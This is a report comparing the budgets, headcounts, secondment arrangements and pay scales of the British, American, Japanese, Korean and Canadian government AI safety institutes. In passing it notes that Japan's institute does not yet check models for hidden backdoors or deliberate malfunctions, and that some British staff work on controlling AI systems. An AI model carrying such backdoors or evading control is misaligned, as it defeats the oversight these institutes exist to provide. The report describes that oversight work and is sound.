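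There was no new figure for fiscal 2025. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* notes that Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that broadly extends the previous year's funding instead of setting out a new budget. NIST may well have kept the institute at around $10 million, but that is an inference from how such laws work, and a table that lists $10 million as enacted for the institute in fiscal 2025 overstates what is known.

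The record for NIST's AI work as a whole is better. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives $51 million for fiscal 2025, of which the agency committed $38.2 million during the year. For fiscal 2026 it expected to commit $70 million against new funding of $56 million, so roughly $14 million had to come from earlier years. NIST's table doesn't show how much of the delay was at the institute. Hiring there was probably slow in fiscal 2025, because the institute changed its name and mission that year.

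Congress settled the fiscal 2026 budget in January 2026, three and a half months late and after a record government shutdown. Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's instructions that NIST spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through US CAISI. NIST could therefore have given US CAISI less than $10 million without breaking the instructions.

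Both directions are in the explanatory statement, not the text of the law, but under the law the statement governs how agencies allocate the funds (Congressional Record, 2026). Agencies must also send Congress a spending plan within 45 days. That plan is the place to look for the exact amount that NIST set aside for US CAISI in fiscal 2026.

### What the institute draws from NIST

In its request for fiscal 2027, NIST puts US CAISI's existing base at $11 million, $1 million more than Congress named for 2026. The difference is probably an adjustment for inflation and similar costs, for which NIST added $947,000 to its AI line. Adding all of that to $10 million gives $10.947 million, and adding the further $16.053 million that NIST requested gives exactly $27 million, the total in the request. NIST could instead be topping up the institute from its general AI funds, but the matching total makes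 this less likely.

The same arithmetic resolves a discrepancy between two NIST papers. On 16 June 2026, the agency's budget director and policy director gave the proposed increase as $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). NIST's AI line rises by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million, but that includes the $947,000 adjustment. Their slide seems to count the adjustment twice, once in the base and once in the increase, so the better figure for the proposed total is $27 million.

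If this reading is right, US CAISI receives no visible cash subsidy from the rest of NIST's AI programme. Its hidden support comes as expertise and shared services. US CAISI accounts for about a fifth of an AI budget line that pays for 93 posts in fiscal 2026, and the other four fifths fund measurement scientists and standards experts whom it can presumably consult. NIST's central offices handle contracts, personnel, computers and buildings for the whole agency, and US CAISI has no box of its own on the agency's current or proposed organisation chart. An independent body of the same size would have to buy all these services, so $10 million would pay for noticeably fewer evaluators.

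NIST, which hosts US CAISI, asked for a fiscal 2027 budget that would cut its total laboratory funding from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The AI increase is the only programme increase in the request, which would cut quantum science, biotechnology, cybersecurity and basic measurement. Some of the colleagues whom US CAISI might consult on cyberattacks and biological weapons work in programmes that face cuts, although NIST did not plan to reduce the number of posts in them.

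### What the $16 million would buy

The request is unusually informative about the balance between staff and outside work, because NIST had to break the increase down by type of spending:

| Type of spending | Amount | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | $5.1 million | 32% |
| Research contracts and services from outside government | $5.1 million | 32% |
| Grants | $0.8 million | 5% |
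| Equipment, communications, federal services and other costs | $5.0 million | 31% |

Less than a third of the new money would go to the institute's own staff, and slightly more would go to contractors and grant recipients. Some of the contract money could still support in-house evaluation, for example if NIST rents computing from a cloud company, but the budget categories are too broad to tell.

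The first-year budget also understates the annual cost of staff. NIST planned 34 new posts but assumed that a quarter of the salary bill would go unspent while it recruited. If every post were filled for the full year, salaries would cost $4.9 million instead of $3.7 million, before benefits. Unless the budget grew again, NIST would have to cover the extra cost by cutting spending on contracts or equipment.

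About $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million is for research on frontier models and the publication of evaluations. NIST told Congress that US CAISI would publish eight reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five respectively by 2029. The number of reports is a crude measure, since thorough and quick evaluations count equally, but it shows that NIST expected the present budget to support only a handful of published tests a year.

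### Where fiscal 2027 stands

In its May 2026 report, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended a good deal less, up to $15 million for US CAISI. NIST would also have to use that money to run a grant programme on AI chip security and ways to verify where the chips are. The committee did not say how large the programme should be. If it took $5 million, the institute would have $10 million for everything else, the same as in 2026, so a 50% budget increase might not add any money for testing.

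The Senate was further behind. Its bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft for the committee's use on 12 November. The introduction to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. If the final law includes a sum for US CAISI, it will most likely be in the accompanying statement, as in 2026.

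Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 under another continuing resolution, this time a temporary one. It expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and the two chambers are still negotiating. Temporary resolutions usually hold agencies to the previous year's spending rate and stop them from starting new projects. In early December 2026, US CAISI is therefore probably operating on close to its 2026 budget, and NIST cannot fill the 34 posts.

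Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee advanced a bill on 25 June 2026 to write US CAISI into law and authorise funding for it. This is evidently the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the committee approved by 29 votes to 0. An authorisation permits Congress to spend money on a purpose, but the money comes from a separate appropriation, which is often smaller than the amount authorised. If the bill passes, it would mainly help the institute by making it permanent, since a later administration could not close it without a new law.

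### Canada

Canada's federal budget of April 2024 included C$50 million over five years for a safety institute, starting in 2024–25. The government launched the institute, Canadian CAISI, that November, more than seven months into the first year. An average of C$10 million a year therefore almost certainly overstates early spending and understates later spending, unless the government let the unused money lapse.

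How the C$50 million is split between bodies matters more than how it is split between years, because CIFAR and the National Research Council, which run the two research streams, are outside the ministry, ISED. CIFAR's share comes from ISED, but the council also has its own budget from parliament. If ISED transfers money to the council for each project, the C$50 million covers that work, but if the council's researchers stay on its ordinary payroll, Canada spends more on the institute than the total shows. The total may also leave out the pay of the ISED officials who manage the institute, though this is a smaller amount.

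The Canadian government publishes the value and dates of individual contribution agreements, and the annual Public Accounts list large transfers by recipient. These records should show how much CIFAR gets and when. A change in Canadian CAISI's total budget would probably appear in ISED's departmental plan or in the estimates that parliament votes on. The federal budget of November 2025 again concentrated its new AI money on public computing, which is not part of Canadian CAISI's budget, just as a national computing centre is not part of Korea AISI's. Until one of these papers gives a new total, C$50 million is best quoted as a sum the government promised in 2024.

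### Computing as a hidden budget

Computing is probably the largest resource missing from the totals, especially in Britain. UK AISI has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for researchers that the government pays for separately. Civil Service World reported that the 2025 Spending Review, the government's multi-year budget settlement, listed the resource's twentyfold expansion and the institute's £240 million as separate items. One of the supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025.

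Access to a public supercomputer matters a great deal when staff run a model whose weights are available to download, retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, or build small models for experiments. An institute without such access has to rent machines from its cash budget or leave the work to others. Access helps little when evaluators question a company's closed model through its usual interface, because the model runs on the company's computers and the institute either pays for the use or gets it free.

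Priority access is a place near the front of the queue, and it has no fixed price. Universities and companies also use the supercomputers, so adding the machines' full cost to the institute's budget would be a mistake. It is fairer to charge the institute for its share of the time. An imaginary machine that costs £200 million to buy, lasts five years and needs £20 million a year for power and staff would cost £60 million a year in total, as much as UK AISI's whole planned budget. An institute with priority access might use 5 percent of the machine's time, worth £3 million a year, or half of it, worth £30 million.

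Adding the value of the access to the cash budget would require usage records, which show the hours each user took. Without those records, it is sensible to report the cash budget and the access separately.

In the United States, more of the computing seems to be in the institute's own budget. NIST's requested increase includes $1.8 million for equipment and $1.9 million for communications, utilities and similar charges, although not all of this is for running models. US CAISI might also use the supercomputers of another agency, whose budget would then cover the cost. Canada's case resembles Britain's. In its 2024 budget, the Canadian government promised C$50 million for the institute and C$2 billion, 40 times as much, for AI computing, mainly for researchers and companies. Any of that capacity that Canadian CAISI's researchers use will be on top of the C$50 million.

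Free computing also affects how an institute divides its budget between staff and outside work. If two institutes each have £60 million and one has to spend £20 million on cloud services, the other can hire far more people for the same published budget. Even in the same currency, a British total that excludes computing is therefore not quite comparable with an American total that includes some.

### The totals, with their periods and status

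| Institute | Amount | Period | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £100 million | Start-up money from 2023, no single year | Announced, for the earlier taskforce | Government announcement, April 2023 |
| UK AISI | £66 million | 2025–26 | Planned budget | DSIT |
| UK AISI | £240 million (£60 million a year) | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Planned budget | DSIT |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2024 | Enacted, as a maximum | Explanatory statement, March 2024 |
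| US CAISI | No new amount | Fiscal 2025 | Full-year continuing resolution | Federal Budget IQ |
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Enacted, as a maximum | Federal Budget IQ |
| US CAISI | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested | NIST |
| US CAISI | Up to $15 million, including chip-security grants | Fiscal 2027 | Recommended by a House committee | House Appropriations Committee |
| Canadian CAISI | C$50 million | Five years from 2024–25 | Announced in the federal budget | Federal budget, April 2024 |

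## How many people work at each institute

UK AISI is by far the largest of the five institutes, with about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. J-AISI has about 30 staff in total. Figures for US CAISI range from about 30 to about 60, and the last firm count for Korea AISI is eight people on its opening day in November 2024. Japan's official comparisons do not include Canada's institute. Legislatures vote on budgets in public, but an institute inside a ministry or agency can often choose whether to publish its headcount, so several of the available figures come from another country's officials.

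### Japan's 30 people

The Japan AI Safety Institute reported about 30 staff in March 2026, including full-time and part-time employees. The Cabinet Office counted 31 in its paper of 7 April, including people who also work for IPA or RIKEN. Neither figure is a full-time equivalent.

In August 2026 the blog veda.ng still repeated an older count of around 23 staff at J-AISI, taken from "public write-ups", although J-AISI itself had for months put the number at about 30.

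The government set its staffing targets for J-AISI within two weeks in December 2025. In the draft of the AI Basic Plan, Japan's first national plan under the AI Act, it proposed to expand the institute "immediately" to about double its staff of roughly 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December, Prime Minister Takaichi then told the ministers for AI strategy and industry to aim for 200 people, on a par with Britain. The governing party proposed 60 as a first step on the same day. The cabinet adopted the Basic Plan on 23 December and kept the wording "about twice the current level".

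Doubling J-AISI's staff is cabinet policy, while 200 people is a goal the prime minister set without a date. The Cabinet Office's April roadmap has J-AISI growing to 60 people in fiscal 2026 (ending March 2027) and to 100 by fiscal 2028 (ending March 2029). Even if J-AISI keeps to this schedule, it will be only halfway to 200 more than three years after the instruction. The roadmap ends there and gives no date for reaching 200.

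The Cabinet Office's comparison also gives UK AISI a target of 300 staff, so if the Japanese institute grows to 200, it might still be a third smaller than the British one.

### Whether J-AISI is reaching 60

J-AISI had roughly 30 people when the government drafted the Basic Plan in December and 31 in the April paper, so "immediately" has meant months at least. The delay is unsurprising, because the supplementary money became usable only in January and the government began asking ministries for staff in mid-February. J-AISI itself moved quickly and had a guide for recruits and secondees ready by 26 December, a week after the prime minister's instruction.

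J-AISI had 31 staff in April and needs 29 more by the end of March 2027. The Cabinet Office was arranging for ministries to lend it 13 people, who would start between April and July 2026. If all of them came and nobody left, the total would be 44. The other 16 would have to come mainly from J-AISI's own hiring, which prioritizes researchers and engineers.

J-AISI took 26 months to grow to 31 people, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate it would add 14 people in the year to March 2027, for a total of about 45. To reach 60, it has to recruit twice as fast. J-AISI says that AI specialists are scarce in Japan and abroad, and that limits on the treatment of civil servants make hiring harder.

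J-AISI's July 2026 slides name its director and four other senior staff but give no total, so the April count is still the latest. A total in the forties is a reasonable guess for late 2026, provided the ministries sent the people they were asked for. Sixty by March looks possible but unlikely. J-AISI's next annual report should show whether it got there, if it again gives a count for the last month of the fiscal year.

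However, the 31 includes concurrent posts, and the Cabinet Office did not limit the target of 60 to full-time staff. The government could meet the target by giving 16 researchers at RIKEN or IPA a second title at J-AISI, without adding any full-time evaluators. That might still be useful, since the partner institutes have expertise that J-AISI lacks, but total working time would fall far short of doubling. The new total will therefore be hard to interpret without knowing how many concurrent posts it includes.

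### South Korea

The Korean figures are mostly plans. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the science ministry presented a plan in October 2024 for 10 ETRI staff to run the institute at its opening, together with people on loan from other institutions. About 20 more would join the ETRI staff later. On opening day, 27 November, the newspaper reported eight people from ETRI, with an increase to 18 planned by January 2025 and an eventual staff of about 30.

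Both articles give 30 as the final size, but it is unclear whether that includes people on loan from other institutions. The October plan reaches 30 with 10 existing and 20 new ETRI staff, so people on loan would be additional. The opening-day article says only "about 30 staff members", which could include them. The October article, which is in English, says the 20 new staff will join "after 2025", but the ministry wanted 18 people by January 2025, so it more likely meant "from 2025 onward".

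Eight people is very few for an institute with separate divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. Even if none of them had worked on administration or foreign relations, there would have been fewer than three per division. The newspaper mentioned the staff shortage as a limitation, particularly for international cooperation. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies formed a consortium around the institute. Their researchers are not institute staff, though they may add a good deal to what it can do.

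The newspaper reported the increase to 18 only two months before it was due, so it may well have happened, perhaps late. The figure of 30 has no similar support. Korea AISI's careers page lists the kinds of people it wants, such as specialists in testing language models, in attacks on their safeguards and in safety-critical software, but not how many. In August 2026 veda.ng could not find a page that gave both the institute's headcount and the money it had actually received.

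Korea AISI's figure of "about 30" staff is a target from 2024, and neither ETRI nor the science ministry has published a later count. The larger budget planned for 2026 may have paid for some hiring. J-AISI's figure is also about 30 but counts actual staff, so the match doesn't show that the two institutes are the same size.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute publishes only the number of its technical staff, more than 100, so the totals come from other sources:

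- about 130 in November 2024, in The Asia Business Daily's article on the Korean opening;
- about 200 or more in September 2025, of whom 90 were specialists, in the Cabinet Office's comparison;
- about 200 in J-AISI's report of March 2026.

On these figures, UK AISI added about 70 people in ten months, more than twice J-AISI's entire staff. It passed 200 less than two years after it took over from the taskforce, although the taskforce had already recruited some of those people. UK AISI's technical team has grown more slowly recently, from 90 to a little over 100, if the Japanese term for "specialists" covers the same people as the British "technical staff". The Japanese term could easily be narrower and exclude software engineers, for example.

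These totals don't fit well with a rule of thumb from the American think tank IFP, which gives six to ten technical staff for every member of support staff, in line with organisations such as UK AISI. With 100 technical staff, the institute would have 10 to 17 support staff, so a total of 200 would leave more than 80 people who are neither. Many of them could be policy and strategy staff, since IFP counts policy teams separately from support, but that would be a large policy team for a research organisation. Alternatively, the 200 may include people whom the institute doesn't count in its teams, such as fellows or contractors. A total from the British government, with a breakdown, would resolve this.

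The target of 300 also comes from the Cabinet Office's comparison, which gives no date for it. It is hard to reconcile with the British budget plans, which fall from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million a year. With 200 staff, £66 million is £330,000 per person for all spending, including salaries, grants and computing. With 300 staff, £60 million would be £200,000 per person. UK AISI could employ 300 people on that budget only if it spent less on grants or outside purchases, or if DSIT's successor paid for some of the staff from another budget. The 300 may be an ambition from before DSIT set the budget.

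### The United States

Two Japanese sources give staff totals for US CAISI. A Cabinet Office table that uses information from 2024 lists about 30 people and a target of 80, while J-AISI's report of March 2026 lists about 60. In August 2026, veda.ng noted that the US institute still had no public headcount comparable to the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the summer of 2026, reports only that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. If UK AISI has about 200 people, US CAISI has fewer than 67, which is compatible with either total but closer to 60.

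The figure of 60 staff probably includes people who are not on the institute's own budget. IFP puts the institute's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund. IFP also estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with benefits and overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for contracts or computing, and 60 people would cost $21 million. A staff of 60 is still possible, because junior and administrative staff cost less and NIST or another agency may pay for some of the people who work there.

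NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites AI experts to join in several ways, including as federal employees and guest researchers. A guest researcher can do the same testing as an employee but might not be included in a headcount.

The US institute's leadership has changed often. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. The Cabinet Office's paper of 7 April 2026 lists Austin Mayron as head. Transformer reports that later that month the White House removed his successor, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall for his "scientific leadership", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

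By October 2026 the US government had renamed US CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, with an extra "S" that is easy to miss in a search). NIST now uses the new name on the institute's page.

That month the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and the national cyber director. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which cited a White House official. In November, however, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Under that arrangement they could stay on the Commerce Department's payroll, and the headcount would not change. Three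 people would be 5 to 10 percent of the staff, depending on which total is right, and their seniority makes the loss larger than that.

The Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also mentions departures from the institute and calls it "tiny", but doesn't say how many people have left or how many work there, so the number of evaluators who have left is unclear. Some well-known researchers were still there in the summer. Transformer names Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, as the institute's head of AI safety, and says its staff are widely thought to be among the strongest technical talent in Washington.

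NIST's request for fiscal 2027 includes 34 new posts, which it cannot fill under the temporary budget. They would bring US CAISI to 64 staff if it now has 30, still short of the 2024 target of 80, or to 94 if it now has 60. NIST's budget would be much clearer if it listed the institute's current number of posts beside the new ones.

IFP estimated that the institute would need $84 million a year to carry out all the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. IFP's cost rules add 10 percent to the pay bill for overheads, and then 18 percent of the result for contracts, grants and computing. Under those rules, $84 million would pay for roughly 185 people, close to the size of UK AISI. IFP also described a smaller version of the institute at $26 million a year, which would pay for about 57 people under the same rules. This version would run basic evaluations and have little capacity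 for work with industry or foreign partners.

### Canada

Neither Japanese comparison includes the Canadian CAISI. In its April paper, the Cabinet Office groups Canada with Singapore and South Korea as countries that rely on open-source work and the research community, while it describes Britain and the United States as building up evaluation capacity inside government. The description of Canada fits its two research streams, which are both run outside the ministry, and suggests that the institute's own office in the ministry is small.

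The budget sets a loose upper limit on the number of staff. If the ministry spent the average of C$10 million a year entirely on its own staff, at an assumed C$200,000 each, it could employ 50 people. It also has to pay for research at CIFAR from the same money, so the real number is very likely well below 50.

A proper count would start with Canada's online directory of federal employees, which lists them by department and unit. The directory would show the ISED officials who run the institute, but not which National Research Council researchers work on its projects or for how much of their time. A count of either group would exclude the university researchers whom CIFAR funds.

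### Technical staff compared

Only UK AISI has a published figure for technical staff:

| Institute | Total staff | Technical staff | Target or plan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | About 30 (March 2026, full-time and part-time); 31 (April 2026, with concurrent posts) | No separate figure | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028, 200 without a date | Japan AI Safety Institute; Cabinet Office |
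| Korea AISI | 8 (November 2024, ETRI staff only) | No separate figure | 18 by January 2025, later about 30 | The Asia Business Daily |
| UK AISI | About 200 (March 2026) | 90 specialists (September 2025); over 100 (2026) | 300 without a date | Japan AI Safety Institute; Cabinet Office; AI Security Institute |
| US CAISI | About 30 (2024); about 60 (March 2026) | No separate figure | 80 (2024 target) | Cabinet Office; Japan AI Safety Institute |
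| Canadian CAISI | No figure | No figure | No figure | – |

J-AISI had 31 staff in the April count, so even if all of them were technical, UK AISI would have at least three times as many technical staff. The true ratio is almost certainly higher, because some of the 31 plan projects, deal with ministries or look after international contacts. If technical staff made up 45 percent of J-AISI, the share the Cabinet Office reports for UK AISI, J-AISI would have about 14 and UK AISI seven times as many.

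US CAISI has at most about 27 technical staff if it employs 30 people, or about 55 if it employs 60, based on IFP's ratio of technical to support staff. Any policy staff would lower both numbers. The American technical team is therefore probably between a quarter and a half the size of the British one, and it could be about as large as all of J-AISI or nearly twice as large.

Korea AISI's planned staff of 30 would be in the same range as J-AISI's, and it is similarly unclear how many of them would test models. Not all technical staff are evaluators, even in Britain, where some of the 100 work on remedies such as better safeguards and ways to control AI systems.

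## Ministry secondments, shared posts and pay limits

J-AISI relies on other organisations for a large part of its staff, and Korea AISI opened with staff posted from elsewhere in ETRI. To enlarge J-AISI, in 2026 the Japanese government asked ministries to lend it officials, and IPA introduced a special pay scale for AI specialists. The borrowed officials would mostly write guidelines, run the office and deal with other bodies, so J-AISI's capacity to test models depends much more on the specialists it can attract with the new pay scale.

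### Who employs the people at J-AISI

J-AISI's secretariat is part of IPA, so its recruits become IPA employees. J-AISI's guide for recruits and secondees, dated 26 December 2025, puts the staff at 35, 20 of them full-time. If the other 15 worked two or three days a week, as J-AISI offers part-time secondees in the guide, the total would be between 26 and 29 full-time equivalents. If they worked one day a week, it would be 23.

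J-AISI's total of 35 is hard to reconcile with the 31 in the Cabinet Office's April paper. The April figure was probably not a new count, because the Cabinet Office had already given 31 in *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a paper on its response to the governing party's proposals. Officials presented that paper on 22 January, according to the minutes, *第 2 回人工知能戦略推進会議幹事会 議事要旨* (2026). J-AISI's total may also include people whom the Cabinet Office left out, such as expert advisers whom IPA pays by the hour.

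The Cabinet Office did not say how many of the 31 hold concurrent posts at IPA or RIKEN. A RIKEN researcher with a second title at J-AISI brings expertise that the institute could not easily hire. But RIKEN presumably still decides whether that person is promoted, and the researcher has to split the working week between RIKEN's projects and the institute's.

J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at Sompo Holdings and its insurance company, Sompo Japan, according to J-AISI's July 2026 slides. In December, one of her two deputies also ran IPA's digital infrastructure centre. The other, Nishimura, had no second job. He had previously worked at the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office, and he now also heads the secretariat.

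The Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a neutral third party, so its director's outside job deserves some scrutiny. Sompo mainly uses AI and does not build frontier models, so her conflict of interest is much smaller than an AI developer's executive would have. Some conflict remains because J-AISI also writes guidance for companies that use AI. Her limited time is probably a bigger problem than the conflict of interest. J-AISI is trying to double its staff, which requires a lot of its director's attention, and there is no public data on how she divides her week.

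Companies also lend staff to J-AISI, under contracts in which IPA pays the employer a salary for each secondee at IPA's own rates. Full-time secondees are meant to be core members of J-AISI, and they go back to their company one day a month to report and to find out what it needs. If an engineer normally earns more than IPA pays, the company presumably covers the difference, so part of J-AISI's real staff cost would be in company accounts.

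In return, the guide offers employers up-to-date, non-confidential information and the chance to propose work for J-AISI. A company cannot bid for contracts on a project its secondee handles, but it can bid for J-AISI's other contracts. This rule prevents the most obvious abuse, but a secondee could still hear about other contracts early or help write guidelines that their employer will have to follow.

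In its March 2026 annual report, J-AISI described two problems with these arrangements: its participating organisations have different rules and computer systems for handling information, and its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. A company that shares an unreleased model for testing wants to know exactly who can see it, which is harder to guarantee when members of the testing team also belong to RIKEN or a private company. In its April paper, the Cabinet Office proposed using Japan's security clearance system to protect information at J-AISI. This would help with access but would not reduce the number of bodies the institute answers to.

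### The plan to borrow 13 officials

The governing Liberal Democratic Party made secondments the second point of its emergency proposal of 19 December 2025. It wanted every ministry to send someone to J-AISI, and the ministries most involved in digital policy to send several. It meant the secondments to benefit J-AISI and also to help each ministry train its own experts in AI safety and security, because AI affects every field of government.

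In January the Cabinet Office asked J-AISI to work out how many people it wanted and with what skills, and allowed for staff from other public agencies as well as ministries. From mid-February the government sent requests only to the ministries it considered necessary. The April plan has 13 secondees, though officials were still settling the number. If each of the twelve ministries and agencies that take part in J-AISI sent one person, at most one of them could send two.

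The Cabinet Office divided the 13 posts by task:

| Task | Officials |
|---|---|
| Running the organisation: planning, accounts, contracts, personnel, internal rules, and dealings with government and companies | 3 |
| Liaison with foreign AI safety institutes | 1 |
| Safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, plus data quality and certification | 5 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
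| Surveys of how people use AI, including improper development and use | 1 |

None of these tasks is described as testing models. The three security posts come closest, since J-AISI intends to assess whether people could misuse advanced models for serious harm. The Cabinet Office noted in the same paper that J-AISI did not yet check models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The three officials could start those checks, but they could equally spend their time collecting incident reports and passing them to the cybersecurity office and the defence ministry. The five people on guidelines would help decide what a safe medical or financial system is, which is useful to evaluators but isn't model testing.

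The Cabinet Office was willing to take people of any rank who could do the work, but it expected most to be deputy directors or section chiefs. In a Japanese ministry, these are early- or mid-career officials who draft policy and negotiate with other offices. Few of them will have trained or tested a large model. J-AISI seems to agree, since its recruitment guide mentions officials on loan from ministries only among the backgrounds for the strategy and planning team. For the technical team, the institute looks for developers, AI researchers and people with experience in security or evaluation.

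The secondees were due between April and July 2026, for one or two years. Some ministries had contacted the government early, after the party's proposal, but the minutes of the April meeting record only questions from participants, and no agreement by any ministry to send someone. J-AISI's July slides list secondment and concurrent posts as ways for ministries to take part, but don't give the number of people who had arrived or the ministries that sent them. According to the Cabinet Office's record, Prime Minister Takaichi again promised on 10 July to strengthen J-AISI's functions and staffing so that the government could evaluate advanced AI. She also promised to use outside technical talent for the government's AI organisation as a whole, but gave no figures for either promise.

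The result of the published plan has not been made public. IPA's annual report for fiscal 2026 may help, because Japanese public agencies normally report how many of their staff are on loan from the government. But that total will cover all of IPA, and the report will show J-AISI's share only if IPA breaks the total down.

It is also unclear who pays the 13 secondees. Officials who go to a Japanese public agency usually join its payroll and keep the right to return to their ministry. If J-AISI's secondees do the same, they would cost ¥117 million a year, assuming ¥9 million each. That is easily affordable in 2026 but would be a substantial regular expense after the supplementary money ends.

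### What J-AISI can pay specialists

J-AISI's annual report attributes the institute's hiring difficulties partly to limits on how civil servants are treated. IPA's employees are not legally civil servants, but agencies of its kind have to take civil service pay into account when they set their own. The party's third proposal was meant to address this problem by letting J-AISI hire Japanese and foreign experts on its own authority, at higher and more flexible annual salaries than those of civil servants.

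The government acted quickly on pay. In January the Cabinet Office gave METI and IPA the task of changing the pay rules, and on 3 March 2026, less than eleven weeks after the proposal, IPA brought in a separate scale for J-AISI specialists. It has seven grades. IPA's ordinary rules for fixed-term staff and for its board members show how large the change is:

| Pay scale at IPA | Yearly pay | Main items left out |
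|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full-time, fixed-term staff | ¥3.1 million to ¥8.1 million | Bonus, overtime and other allowances |
| J-AISI specialists | ¥9 million to ¥20.55 million | Commuting and a few other allowances |
| President of IPA, based in Tokyo | ¥16.8 million | Bonus |

The lowest specialist grade pays more than the highest ordinary one, although the bonus narrows the gap. With a bonus worth four months' pay, the top of the ordinary scale would be ¥10.8 million. The two highest specialist grades exceed the president's salary before bonus. That is a big concession for a Japanese public agency. IPA's president can also set a different salary in special circumstances, so ¥20.55 million is not an absolute limit.

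IPA reserves the scale for people with advanced expertise who also have a degree of responsibility and a supervisory role. A leading researcher who builds up an evaluation team would fit this description well. The younger engineers who run most of the tests might not, and IPA would then have to employ them on the ordinary scale or use the exception in those rules.

The specialists' contracts can also last no more than five years in total, including renewals, and IPA pays them no retirement allowance. Someone leaving a large Japanese company, where such allowances reward long service, would lose a significant benefit. A researcher who expects to return to a university or move to an AI company may not mind these terms much.

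IPA's president sets each specialist's term and grade, and J-AISI has no power to hire on its own. This may make little difference if the president follows J-AISI's advice, but J-AISI still has to go through IPA to make a candidate a competing offer.

J-AISI complained about pay limits on 31 March, four weeks after the new pay scale took effect. It may have written the passage earlier, and four weeks is too short to recruit anyone. The same complaint in the next annual report would be better evidence that the new salaries are too low or reach too few people.

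### South Korea

Korea AISI's first eight staff came from ETRI, not from ministries. The Asia Business Daily's report of the opening mentions no science ministry officials, although some may have joined later. The ministry planned to borrow people from other institutions, which it did not name.

In theory, posting researchers from ETRI laboratories suits an evaluation body better than the Japanese arrangement does. A researcher is more likely to be able to run a test than an official who drafts policy, and already has a permanent employer. But the laboratory loses the researcher. Korea AISI is also in the Pangyo district of Seongnam, far from ETRI's headquarters in Daejeon, so it is hard to work at both places in the same week.

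Pay was an obstacle in Korea too, until the government relaxed the rules in June 2024, five months before the institute opened. Government-funded research institutes may now pay staff from their technology royalties, which effectively removes the salary cap for their researchers, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. ETRI gained the most, because it had earned 101.2 billion won in royalties over three years.

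The day after the announcement, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, named Ha Jung-woo, who led AI research at the internet company Naver's cloud business, as a candidate for director. Bang saw the new rule as a way to attract the best scholars. To show how hard this would be, the newspaper noted that Naver's chief executive received 600 million won in 2023 before bonuses, twice as much as one of the best-paid heads of a government-funded institute. Kim Myuhng-joo, a university professor, became director. It isn't clear whether pay decided the matter, since Ha may have had other reasons to stay at Naver.

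ETRI could easily use royalties to raise the pay of a small team. Giving each of 30 evaluators an extra 50 million won a year would cost 1.5 billion won, or between 4 and 5 percent of its average yearly royalties. But the rule allows this without requiring it. The royalties belong to ETRI as a whole, and staff at the other laboratories that helped to earn them would notice if a new unit received most of the benefit.

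### The UK, the US and Canada

UK AISI has the simplest arrangement because it is a directorate of DSIT and can hire its staff as the department's civil servants. To deal with the pay problem, it offered technical staff an allowance on top of the normal civil service salary. In its 2024 and 2025 job advertisements, the allowance for the most senior technical staff was about as large as the salary, bringing total pay to as much as about £145,000. The Asia Business Daily's 2024 report gave a lower maximum of 200 million won, a little over £110,000 at the time, and mentioned it as a reason why Britain found it easier to recruit.

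At the rough rate of ¥200 to the pound used by Japan's Cabinet Office, the top specialist grade at J-AISI pays about £103,000. That is about 70 percent of the highest British total and not far below the Korean newspaper's figure. Pay can therefore no longer explain most of the difference in size between J-AISI and UK AISI, at least for senior staff. UK AISI started with far more money and recruits in London, where there are many AI researchers.

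Britain also has shared posts. In September 2026 the government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Because she has a technical staff of over 100 under her, splitting her time between two posts does much less harm than it would at an institute of about 30 people.

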